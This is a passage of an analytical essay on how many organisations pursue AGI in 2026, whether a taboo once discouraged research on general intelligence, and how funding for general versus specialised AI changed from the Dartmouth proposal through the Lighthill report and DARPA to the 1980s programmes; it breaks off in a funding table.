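Longer lists of new companies exist, but they weren't compiled to count AGI developers. *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, found at least nine AI companies that had reached a valuation of a billion dollars within six months of their founding. Because it selected companies by valuation, they include AGILINK, which makes robot hands and had already delivered 8,000 of them. Another is the company that Lin Junyang founded after leading Alibaba's Qwen models. Its website lists digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and real products as its areas of work. The article interprets the company's name, which refers to pragmatics, as Lin's view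 of where AGI ought to go. This journalist's interpretation is a good reason to look more closely at the company, but it doesn't establish that the company is trying to build AGI.

The same caution applies to aggregators and automatically compiled lists of startups. They are useful for finding names, but someone still has to find a new laboratory's own statement of its purpose to decide whether it belongs in a count.

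### When the words change

A company's stated goal may not include the term "AGI" even if the company is trying to build very general systems. Recursive self-improvement was the most crowded field for new AI companies in 2026, according to the Chinese startup review *本周AI项目推荐｜Mirendil、INT21、rekursiv.ai ……最热门RSI 公司都在“自我改进”什么* (樊, 2026). One example is Core Automation, which Jerry Tworek founded in March after working on GPT-4 and on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Five years earlier, founders with the same plans might well have called their companies AGI projects. A search for "AGI" would miss any that now mention only self-improvement, so the number of AGI companies would seem to fall even as more people tried to build very general systems.

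Conversely, some companies use "self-improvement" for something small. The term can cover both a program that tests and adjusts its own settings and a system that could replace a whole research department. Counting every company that uses it would repeat the 2020 survey's problem with firms that were AGI projects in name only.

Developers may also drop AGI from their mission statements because they decide it has been achieved. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that it had been. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that recent research papers contradicted this claim. A company whose leaders agree with Huang can hardly keep naming AGI as a future goal, and will probably call its goal superintelligence instead, as Meta does in the name of its AI division.

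The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's rule accommodates some of these changes because it allows other names for the goal. But it counts deep-learning teams only if they explicitly say they are trying to build AGI, so whether the largest companies are counted now depends on how they word their aims.

### One list under three rules

The table applies different counting rules to the same twelve organisations: the nine large developers above, two of the newest laboratories and one small project that has survived from 2020. The selection deliberately includes awkward cases, so the totals illustrate how much the choice of rule affects the count and do not estimate the size of the field.

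Under the wording rule, an organisation counts if it or its leader has said that it is pursuing AGI or superintelligence, using one of those terms. Under the frontier rule, an organisation counts if it builds the most advanced general-purpose models, however it describes its work. The table uses the five leading developers for which Epoch AI estimates computing power as the frontier group. The last column applies the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's 2020 rule.

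| Organisation | Wording rule | Frontier rule | 2020 survey rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| NARS | Yes | No | Yes |
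| AMI Labs | No | No | Yes |
| Discovery Loop | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **8 or 9** | **5** | **10 or 11** |

Applying the 2020 survey rule to the same twelve organisations gives twice as many AGI developers as applying the frontier rule. Eleven of the twelve pass at least one test, but only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI indisputably pass all of them.

Some of these classifications rest on thin evidence. Meta is borderline under the wording rule because its statement contains "general intelligence" without "artificial", while its division's name contains "superintelligence". Alibaba passes the 2020 survey rule because of one hopeful sentence about its methods, but Tencent got onto the 2020 list in much the same way. AMI Labs passes if its work is LeCun's attempt at human-level AI, which is a natural interpretation but not a certain one.

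Anthropic fails the wording rule. Whether it passes the 2020 survey rule depends on whether "powerful AI" and recursive self-improvement count as other names for AGI or superintelligence. Applying the deep-learning exception literally would exclude the company. Most people would find a list of AGI developers in 2026 odd without Anthropic, so the rule seems to be at fault.

The frontier rule also requires an arbitrary choice of how close to the frontier a company must be. In an October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, the best freely downloadable model for cybersecurity tasks came from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and was six to seven months behind the frontier. A rule that allowed a one-year gap could therefore admit Zhipu, and probably Alibaba and DeepSeek, for a total of eight. It would still exclude Safe Superintelligence, which releases no models, although that company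 states its aim more plainly than any other.

About eleven well-funded organisations aim at AGI or superintelligence in late 2026. Eight of Aguirre's nine companies have stated that aim, if Meta's wording counts, and Anthropic is the ninth if judged by its plans. The other two are AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. A search of the companies that talk about self-improvement would very likely add more. There are probably also dozens of small projects, if those on the 2020 list survived at roughly the usual rate.

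### How many people they employ

The number of teams matters less than it did in 2020 because teams now differ enormously in size. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Editor J's *OpenAI Doubles Down*. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. FutureSearch gives about 50 for Safe Superintelligence and about 230 for Reflection AI, up from roughly 60 a year earlier. Discovery Loop had hired 43 people by December.

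The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from minor sites, but they fit other estimates. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch AI's data that OpenAI's staff was growing by a factor of 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of three. It projects 7,400 employees at OpenAI and 14,000 at Anthropic in 2027. At those rates, the 2026 figures would be about 4,400 and 4,700. Both sets of figures rest largely on press reports, so the agreement is not fully independent. The analysis also notes that market research firms often give higher numbers than the press does.

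In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff but were still well behind Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI counts everyone at OpenAI, including people in support jobs whose counterparts at Google work outside the AI division. A division's headcount can also miss people elsewhere in the company who work on AI. The figures go out of date quickly, so to calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that each company's headcount had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months.

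Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 9,500 staff in the first half of 2026, three to ten times the likely total for all 72 projects on the 2020 list. Four months after its founding, Discovery Loop had enough people to meet the survey's definition of medium-large.

Not all of these people are trying to build AGI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that the leading laboratories were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, at 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

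If research made up the same share of existing staff as of vacancies, Anthropic would have had about 600 people in research and OpenAI about 315. Their combined total of roughly 900 is a little below the middle estimate of 1,078 for all 72 projects in 2020. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute tried to measure only the AGI part of each group.

But 900 is almost certainly too low. Vacancies show which departments are expanding. Both companies began as research laboratories and added their sales teams later, so research should make up a larger share of existing staff than of vacancies. The research category may also leave out engineers whose work is essential to building more capable models. For example, OpenAI had 21 open roles for designing its own chips, and Anthropic was hiring people to oversee data centre construction. Denain and Hutcheson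 also warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

These two companies therefore employ somewhere between 900 and 9,500 people whose work could lead to AGI, and 2,000 or 3,000 is plausible. That would match or exceed the whole field in 2020, even without counting Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any company in China. The complaint that only a tiny number of people work on AGI is therefore hard to defend for 2026, unless one agrees with Voss and Jovanović that work on large language models doesn't count. Excluding that work would remove nearly all of this growth, leaving a few of the new laboratories and the projects from the 2020 list that still exist.

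## Testimony that aiming at general intelligence was disreputable

AI companies have hired thousands of people since 2020 to build very general systems. The taboo argument is mainly about the decades before that, and it has four steps:

1. The first AI researchers promised machines as intelligent as people, and failed to build them.
2. Later researchers avoided the goal because they were afraid of looking like cranks.
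3. As a result, fewer people worked on general intelligence.
4. AI progressed more slowly than it would have otherwise.

The first step is largely true. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Nilsson's 2010 history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*). A review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some of the earliest researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. Some may have been so hopeful because they thought that solving chess would be roughly equivalent to solving intelligence in general, which the chess computer Deep Blue later showed to be wrong.

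The fourth step depends on where the main advances in AI came from, which requires case histories. The second and third steps are about what researchers felt and how they responded, and most of the evidence for them is testimony. The second step contains two claims: that researchers avoided the goal, and that they did so out of fear. Testimony that hardly anyone was working on human-level AI supports only the first claim.

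### Nils Nilsson, 1995 to 2010

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI since the 1960s, complained for many years that the field had drifted from its main goal. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) wrote that early AI researchers had aimed to build programs with people's general problem-solving abilities, but that the emphasis had moved to "performance programs", each highly skilled in one area. The article's abstract gives no reason for the change. He believed that AI was starting to move back towards general, humanlike competence, and that the new programs would use the specialised ones as tools.

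Ten years later he was still making the case in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, whose title sounds like the reply he expected. The article proposed an "employment test", which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

In April 2008 Nilsson lectured to Stanford students on the same subject. One slide in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) lists fields that were using AI's tools, from genomics to business. Below the list he wrote that little work was being done towards human-level AI, and added "Why?" The slide doesn't answer the question, but the rest of the lecture suggests that the difficulty of the problem may be one reason. Nilsson went through six approaches that researchers had tried, including imitating the brain and simulating evolution, and said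 we would have to wait and see which would succeed. The last slide jokes that AI is growing younger, with a chart that shows it first as a 40-year-old diagnostician, then in 2005 as a 20-year-old hot-rod driver, and at some unknown date as a 10-year-old human. In other words, AI had managed some expert work long before it could do what any child can do. A researcher who took that lesson seriously might well have avoided human-level AI without fearing anyone's opinion.

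In his 2010 book, Nilsson wrote that human-level AI was "still the goal of many AI researchers". This can be reconciled with the 2008 slide, because people can hope for something without working on it directly. He also thought that many current laboratory projects would probably produce technology needed for human-level AI. One of them, a robotics project called STAIR, was working directly on a challenge he had set in 1996, which was to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without being sent back for reprogramming. The "much derision" he reported was aimed at the singularity, the idea that superintelligent machines will make technological progress unimaginably fast. He mentioned Ben Goertzel's AGI conferences and workshops without expressing disapproval.

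Of these, only Nilsson's remark about respectability, which Santilli copies from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, directly supports the second step. Nilsson thinks worry about respectability has had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". He hears colleagues say that people used to criticise AI for its "flossiness", or showiness, and that the field has now made solid progress and should not risk its reputation. He says this leads researchers to concentrate more on weak AI and less on mechanising human-level intelligence.

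This is fairly good evidence, because Nilsson knew the field well and was reporting the reason his colleagues gave him. However, Santilli, Bostrom and Nilsson count as only one source, and the claim gets stronger each time someone repeats it. Nilsson speaks of "some" researchers. Bostrom writes that there "may" be a lasting cultural effect that makes "many" mainstream researchers reluctant to associate themselves with over-grand ambition. Santilli writes that the researchers of this century in general are very afraid of even trying. Santilli's page gives no date for Nilsson's remark, so a reader can tell from it only that Nilsson meant some time before Bostrom's book appeared in 2014.

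### Minsky, McCarthy and Winston

Bostrom adds that several other founders echoed Nilsson's sentiment, and names Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Patrick Winston. Minsky and Winston certainly thought that AI had gone astray. But in the remarks that journalists recorded, they talked about neglect and gave other reasons for it, without mentioning fear of ridicule.

Minsky told an interviewer in about 1997 that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and had not yet tackled general intelligence. Brian Hayes quotes the interview in his American Scientist article *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He says Minsky had recently made much the same complaint at a mathematics meeting, that the field was neglecting its deepest long-range goals.

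In May 2011 Minsky and Winston sat on a panel at MIT with the linguist Noam Chomsky and others. Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* quotes a Technology Review report that the panellists wanted AI to return to the style of its early years, which was driven more by curiosity and less by narrow applications. Minsky said that robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s "and then something went wrong", Scientific American reported. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* includes his complaint about students who got excited over robots that play soccer or make funny faces without making them any smarter. But students who enjoy such projects aren't necessarily suppressing a more ambitious goal.

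Winston, who ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1972 to 1997, blamed the fall in funding after the Cold War, early attempts to commercialise AI, and a preoccupation with specialities such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011). If he was right, researchers could have left general intelligence for lack of money or to pursue commercial work, whatever they thought of the goal. These reports all describe the same symposium, so together they add only two witnesses.

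On this evidence, McCarthy is the weakest of Bostrom's three examples. Nilsson's book quotes a passage in which McCarthy compares two ways of reaching human-level AI, simulating the human intellect and writing programs that behave intelligently, and says that each should eventually succeed. He evidently thought the goal reasonable, but the passage is not evidence about whether his colleagues were afraid to pursue it.

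### Fringe and mainstream in the 2000s

Younger researchers testify more strongly to scorn. Shane Legg has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s would put you on "the lunatic fringe". The phrase came up again in December 2025, when Hannah Fry introduced him on the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025).

Legg's career suggests that the stigma had limits. He began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, wrote a prize-winning thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, and by 2009 was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. But the prize came from the Singularity Institute, where Goertzel was director of research, so it is weak evidence of what mainstream academics thought of the thesis. Legg had also been a postdoctoral researcher in finance, which could be because AI departments didn't want him or because he was interested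 in finance.

Some behaviour from these years fits the taboo argument well. Goertzel and Wang (2006) introduced the papers from the 2006 workshop in Bethesda in *Advances in artificial general intelligence*, where they insisted that the subject was "far from a frivolous one" and was fit for serious science and engineering. Few editors of a volume on computer vision would feel the need to write that. The most direct evidence that people hid their aims is Goertzel's later account of the workshop, in which researchers turned out to have AGI projects they did not discuss openly.

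The yearly AGI conference is harder to interpret. In 2011 its organisers described it as the only major conference series devoted wholly to building AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. Rejection by mainstream conferences could explain why the field needed its own. But researchers in new specialities often start conferences simply to meet one another, and Goertzel has said that he was building a community partly to attract money and collaborators. The fourth conference, in August 2011, met at Google's headquarters in California, so not everyone outside the community kept their distance.

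Mainstream researchers also discussed the goal under its older name, human-level AI. Andrew Ng held a NeurIPS workshop on it in about 2005, three years before the first AGI conference. The invited speakers included Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning. The organisers asked how the field could make progress towards human-level AI, or at least towards the intelligence of a dog or a mouse. They also asked whether the techniques of the previous ten years, which worked well on limited problems, could be combined to reach the original goal, and if not, where they fell short. The workshop evidently did no lasting harm to Ng's career, since he went on to found Google Brain.

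In about 2022, Ng wrote that AGI had been controversial at the time of the workshop and still was. He felt nostalgic for a time when a larger share of deep-learning researchers worked on algorithms that might help to imitate how the brain learns, though he added that they were a very small group. His account is evidence that numbers were low, but he doesn't say that fear kept them low. In the 2000s, a researcher could discuss human-level AI at a leading conference, at least alongside well-known people, while others kept their AGI projects to themselves. The reaction may have depended on who was speaking, and on whether they presented general intelligence as a distant research question or as something they were about to build. Goertzel and Pennachin's book had presented AGI as a short-term engineering task, and similar promises had embarrassed the field before.

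### How DeepMind's founders remember 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. A profile of Hassabis carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, opens with him on a stage in San Francisco in August of that year. He begins a sentence about approaches to building something, stalls, and then says "AGI". In the profile, he seems to stall because he has just realised he is stating his ambition out loud. That may be the reason, but the writer also describes him as trying to control his nerves, which could explain the pause, and he did still say "AGI" in public.

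Hassabis said that when DeepMind began in 2010, "nobody was talking about AI", in remarks to Fortune more than fifteen years later. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, reposted by Versolexis, he said that almost nobody was working in AI and that everyone thought it was a dead end. His own professors doubted his plans, especially his plan to pursue AI in a company rather than a university, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), but Hassabis says he never cared about their doubts.

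These memories can't be literally accurate. American Scientist reports that in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, an introductory AI course at Stanford attracted 160,000 students when it was opened to everyone online. Hassabis is also talking about AI as a whole, so his remarks don't show that AGI had a worse reputation than other AI. "Dead end" is a judgement about whether the research would work. If his colleagues believed that, they had a good reason to do something else, whether or not they also found the ambition ridiculous.

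An earlier account by the same people is milder. *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) describes some researchers as having supported them since the start of DeepMind and others as having been very sceptical. This support is missing from the later interviews. Hassabis may just have been speaking loosely, but successful founders also have a reason to remember the scorn, since it makes their success more impressive. The 2015 account is closer to the events and probably more reliable, although the founders had already sold the company to Google by then.

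Interviews with founders are bad evidence of how many people the taboo stopped. Founders may exaggerate the scorn they met, but interviews with them can also understate its effect, because they leave out the people it stopped. If ridicule did drive people away from AGI, those it affected most would have gone into other fields or never started, so they would have had no company to promote and no interviewer asking about their early struggles.

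Legg's testimony also mixes scorn for AGI research with scorn for predictions about AGI. He told TIME in 2023 that when he interviewed applicants for jobs at DeepMind, he would often talk about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in deep learning, had thought him pretty crazy. But they were reacting to his forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and both changed their minds in 2023. Someone can think a forecast absurd and still respect the research. The interviews do at least show that DeepMind expected many good candidates to dislike talk of AGI's arrival and dangers, and preferred those who didn't.

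### Whether the taboo lasted

Hassabis and colleagues wrote that by 2015 the climate for ambitious AI research had "much improved" in recent years because of a string of successes, and that the AI winter was over. They also complained that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI was imminent.

The NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, held another workshop on broad machine intelligence in December 2016. Its organisers wrote on the workshop's website (NIPS 2016) that machines could play Go but still lacked hallmarks of human intelligence, such as switching quickly between tasks or learning a skill from a few examples. They described these missing abilities plainly, though their use of the term "machine intelligence" could be read as avoiding the word AGI. OpenAI, founded a year earlier, did use the word, and by 2020 some companies were advertising AGI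 without seeming to work on it. Santilli's claim that researchers this century have been afraid even to try is therefore hard to defend for the years after about 2015, at least in industry.

AGI still attracted scorn. In November 2021, TNW's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* quoted the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who had yet to find work on AGI that she could take seriously, and said that other researchers had mocked the term's proponents. It also reported the investor Peter Thiel's view that Silicon Valley had lost its enthusiasm for AGI. Thiel's evidence was that Elon Musk had stopped talking about it and that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had gone to Fiji and seemed to be working on it less hard.

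Thiel was talking about a few very rich men, whose conversations are a poor guide to what researchers do. DeepMind and OpenAI were both openly pursuing AGI in 2021, and the number of AGI projects had probably changed little between 2017 and 2020. Musk, whom Thiel called a weathervane, started an AGI company, xAI, in 2023. Birhane's comment is better evidence that AGI research had low standing, since she was a researcher at a university. But she was criticising the quality of the work, and a field can have a bad reputation with some academics because they have read its papers and found them poor.

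Andrew Ng gives a different history of the stigma. He wrote that entrepreneurs and business titans had heavily hyped AGI about a decade earlier, in the early 2010s, which made many respectable scientists shy away from talking about it. He compared it with cold fusion, where after repeated disappointments over cheap, unlimited energy, even responsible scientists for a time risked their reputations by mentioning the subject. Apart from Nilsson's, this is the clearest support for the second step from anyone of Ng's standing, and it extends the stigma well past 2010.

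However, Ng blames AGI's bad reputation on recent hype, while Santilli blames it on the failures of earlier generations. If Ng is right, AGI's reputation suffered while money and attention were flowing into it. Ng also drew nearly the opposite lesson. He was glad that the hype had died down, because he thought a quieter atmosphere was better for progress towards AGI. In his later letter *AGI Progress Report*, he noted that language and image models had revived speculation about AGI, and warned that those models were still far from it.

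By 2023, Legg had started an AGI community inside Google DeepMind, with its own messaging channel and regular talks. According to TIME, it had around 600 members, about a quarter of the laboratory's employees. Legg described the members as passionate about AGI. A group of that size is not a lunatic fringe, though a quarter could be read as a surprisingly low share at a company founded to build AGI.

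### Fear of ridicule or lack of a method

Much of this testimony is also compatible with the explanation in *Toward the Starting Line* that researchers avoided general intelligence because they had no idea how to build it. Specialised methods worked very well. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist, contrasts two checkers (draughts) programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM began the first in the early 1950s, gave it goals and subgoals, and had it learn from its own games, partly because he wanted to find out how learning works. Chinook, begun in 1989 at the University of Alberta, searched at least 19 moves ahead and looked up endgames in a database of more than 443 billion positions, without imitating human thinking. It became champion in 1994, and in 2007 its creators proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

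The same thing happened in translation. Researchers had tried to program computers with grammar and meaning, but Google and Microsoft based their services on programs that ignored both and counted which words tend to appear together in matching texts. In 2011 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni blamed "a curious lack of ambition and imagination" for the slow progress from search engines to programs that answer questions. Hayes instead thought the main obstacle was that keyword search already worked so well. A researcher who saw these successes in 2000 would have had good reason to work on narrow problems, even if nobody had ridiculed AGI.

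Others thought the goal was a mistake. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, argued that AI no more needed to copy human abilities than aeroplanes need to copy birds. According to Nilsson, they also pointed out that there was no shortage of humans. People who took this view would not have worked on human-level AI even if their colleagues had admired such work.

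The motives can coexist, since a goal that nobody knows how to reach soon starts to look foolish. But they lead to different expectations, and the table lists some of them.

| What to look for | If researchers mainly feared ridicule | If they mainly lacked a method |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes and unannounced projects | Much more work on general intelligence than in public | About as little as in public |
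| Researchers with secure jobs | They return to the goal once it can't hurt them | They stay with narrow problems too |
| Peer review | Reviewers reject the same paper more often if it mentions AGI | The word makes little difference |
| A famous scientist endorses the goal but offers no new method | More people take it up | Little changes |

On the first test, Goertzel's account of the 2006 workshop favours fear as the explanation. It would be stronger evidence if it included a count, and the people who came to a workshop on AGI were not a random sample of AI researchers.

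The second test weakly favours lack of a method. Winston ran one of the most famous AI laboratories in the world for 25 years and had little reason to worry about looking like a crank. Yet when he explained in 2011 why AI had stagnated, he talked about money, commerce and specialisation. Nilsson and Minsky were also free to say what they liked, and they argued for the goal in public, but by Nilsson's own account his 1995 appeal had produced little work by 2008. That roughly matches the prediction in the last row of the table if the main problem was the lack of a method.

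The witnesses quoted here describe a general attitude, but none of them names a paper that a conference rejected, a job that someone lost or a supervisor who advised a student to drop the subject. Reviewers' reports would be better evidence than anyone's memory. An editor could use them to compare how conferences treated similar papers with and without general aims between, say, 1995 and 2010. Today's attitudes would be easier to study, because a researcher could send reviewers the same paper under two titles, only one of which mentions AGI.

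The return of interest after 2012 is a weak test of whether researchers had stayed away because they lacked workable methods or because the field was disreputable. Hassabis and colleagues credited the better climate to real successes, as one would expect if researchers had been waiting for methods that worked. But success also makes a field respectable. If deep learning provided a method and removed the embarrassment at the same time, both explanations would predict the same rush of new researchers.

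The third step of the taboo argument needs still more evidence, because a stigma can change what researchers say without changing what they do. Suppose ten people in a department want to build AGI. If they all call their work "machine learning" on grant applications and carry on as before, the taboo has made them less honest but hasn't reduced their research. If five of them switch to spam filters, it has halved the effort. Goertzel's hidden projects are at least partly of the first kind, and Ng says only that scientists shied away from talking about AGI. Nilsson is the only witness here who says outright that concern for respectability moved work from strong AI to weak AI, and he doesn't say how much work moved.

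## Who paid for general and for specialised AI, 1956 to 2026

Researchers may have left general intelligence alone because they feared ridicule, had no method, or could find nobody to fund the work. The funding explanation is easier to check than the other two, since grants come with dates, sums and stated purposes. The stated purposes need careful reading, though, because applicants tend to describe their work in whatever way the funder likes.

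### Dartmouth and the grants of the 1960s

The first request for money under the name "artificial intelligence" had entirely general aims. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) said they would try to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They estimated the cost at $13,500, according to the website AIWS. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. That is about $90,000 in 2025 prices.

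The first large sums came from the American military, mainly the Office of Naval Research and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, took charge of ARPA's new computing office in 1962 and believed the leading AI researchers should have enough money for big projects. Nilsson gives two accounts of how Licklider came to fund John McCarthy at Stanford. In the historian Paul Edwards's version, Licklider simply asked McCarthy what he wanted and gave it to him. McCarthy remembered sending in a proposal "to do AI". Licklider hesitated because the two knew each other well, then gave him a small contract that paid for six people from June 1963. Neither account mentions anything the laboratory had to deliver.

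ARPA's exact spending on AI in those years is unknown because its budgets had no separate line for the subject until 1968. Licklider wrote in 1975 that the agency had spent more than $50 million on basic research over more than ten years. That money, perhaps $400 million in 2025 prices, supported much of the early work at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the research institute SRI.

Companies were warier. IBM had employed one of the four people who wrote the Dartmouth proposal, but in about 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI. McCarthy thought the company considered machines as smart as people bad for its image. If he was right, general AI did lose some funding to worries about reputation, although IBM was worried about selling computers rather than about any scientist's career.

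### What Lighthill argued

In Britain the Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, finished in July 1972, and the council published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided the field into three categories according to why people did the work (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1972).

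Category A was advanced automation, the replacement of people for specific purposes such as reading handwriting, translating documents or assembling products. Lighthill judged that it had achieved less than conventional engineering had in the same period. Conventional control methods had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft, and the British authorities were satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. By contrast, he wrote, large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted, and enormous sums spent on machine translation had produced very little. He did find some successes, including DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It worked because its designers had given it a great deal of chemists' knowledge, and he thought every success in the category had a similar explanation.

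Category C was the use of computers to study the central nervous system. A researcher might model part of the visual cortex, for example, and compare the model with experiments. Lighthill thought this research had helped psychology, mostly by exposing unworkable theories, and that the best of it came from people who knew the experimental data well.

Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and was meant to connect the other two. It covered machines or programs that imitated human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving everyday problems, without doing anybody's job. Most research on general intelligence belonged here. Lighthill argued that A and C were sound but separate subjects, so AI was a single field only if B joined them, and he concluded that it had not. He found that programs did well in narrow domains when people had supplied the relevant knowledge,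 but that general-purpose problem solvers had always disappointed. A program that could imitate human problem-solving over a wide field, he wrote, "seems as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has 30 options at each step of a problem. Looking four steps ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and eight steps ahead about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two steps further. Chess programs coped by using rules of thumb written by people, and in 1972 the best ones still played like good club amateurs. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in such programs came from people and that the computer contributed speed.

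Lighthill also considered the best evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English and rearrange them. He admired it greatly, but it needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the method from working in a much wider world.

Some of his reasoning was less careful. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to bear children, and suggested that building robots might be the ideal compensation. He called the theory highly uncertain, but he included it in a document meant to help a council decide whom to fund, which gave researchers some reason to fear for their reputations.

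Most of Lighthill's case, however, is about poor results, so it supports the explanation that the field lacked a method. He predicted that over the next 25 years category A would merge with engineering and category C with psychology and neurobiology, while B would lose prestige and then money. He also reported that people who had studied the work generally thought learning systems able to handle a large store of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, which was about right. But he was advising the people who controlled the money, so his forecast about category B may have helped cause the decline he predicted.

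Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version omits his comments on particular British projects. The council decided on the cuts. Nilsson says they were substantial and hurt work under Donald Michie at Edinburgh, including the robot FREDDY. Michie called the outcome an outrage and said that excellent work by talented young people had been stigmatised as bad science. Neither Lighthill nor Nilsson says how much Britain spent on AI before or after the cuts, so their size is unclear.

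### DARPA asks for applications

American funding changed for a different reason. During the Vietnam War, Congress wanted defence money spent on defence, and in November 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. For several years the amendment mainly changed the paperwork. Larry Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office at the time, did not think he had dropped any project because of it. In its submissions to Congress, his office described the possible impact of AI and left out the theory.

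A few general projects did end. Nilsson and his colleagues at SRI had built Shakey, a wheeled robot that could look around a room, make a plan and push boxes. They wanted to continue the work, but DARPA stopped funding it in 1972. They then persuaded the agency to fund a "computer-based consultant" that would help a person repair equipment. Nilsson called this "pretty much a continuation" of the Shakey research, except that a human carried out the plans. Someone sorting grants by title would classify the first project as general AI and the second as maintenance.

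By the mid-1970s such relabelling was harder. Stephen Lukasik, DARPA's director, insisted on milestones. In March 1975 Licklider, who had returned to the agency, had to ask Nilsson for a chart of planned accomplishments so that he could mark the completed ones in red. Nilsson objects that nobody can draw such a chart for basic research, because researchers discover the problems as they work. George Heilmeier, who succeeded Lukasik that year, wanted computers that could read Morse code through interference, pick out key words in speech and do something useful with sonar. He ended DARPA's programme on understanding speech because he thought it was still basic research, which the National Science Foundation ought to fund. Nilsson concedes that the programme probably was still basic research.

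Nilsson says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry in the 1970s, even though basic research was in trouble. DARPA managers saved work on language by presenting it as a way for commanders to question databases, and in 1976 the agency started a programme on analysing aerial photographs, which lasted more than twenty years. So in the United States the first "AI winter" was largely a change in what the money was for. The change would be hard to see in total spending on AI, but it would have been obvious to a researcher who wanted to build a general-purpose robot.

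When Nilsson proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, possible sponsors sometimes asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" He answered that it was supposed to be general-purpose, which seldom satisfied sponsors with specific problems to solve.

This may be the most useful anecdote in the debate about a taboo. The sponsors' question was reasonable for people with a budget and a problem to solve, and they weren't mocking him. But if most sponsors ask it, specialised research will get the funding even in a field where everybody admires the general goal. A young researcher would learn to propose specialised projects, such as a robot that welds car doors, and might later remember this as a taboo on general research.

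### The programmes of the 1980s

Governments began spending heavily on AI again in the 1980s, partly because they feared one another. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project first, and the American and European programmes were in part responses to it. The table uses the sums in Nilsson's history.

| Programme | Money | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, from 1982) | ¥54.2 billion over ten years, about $380 million | Computers that reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language |
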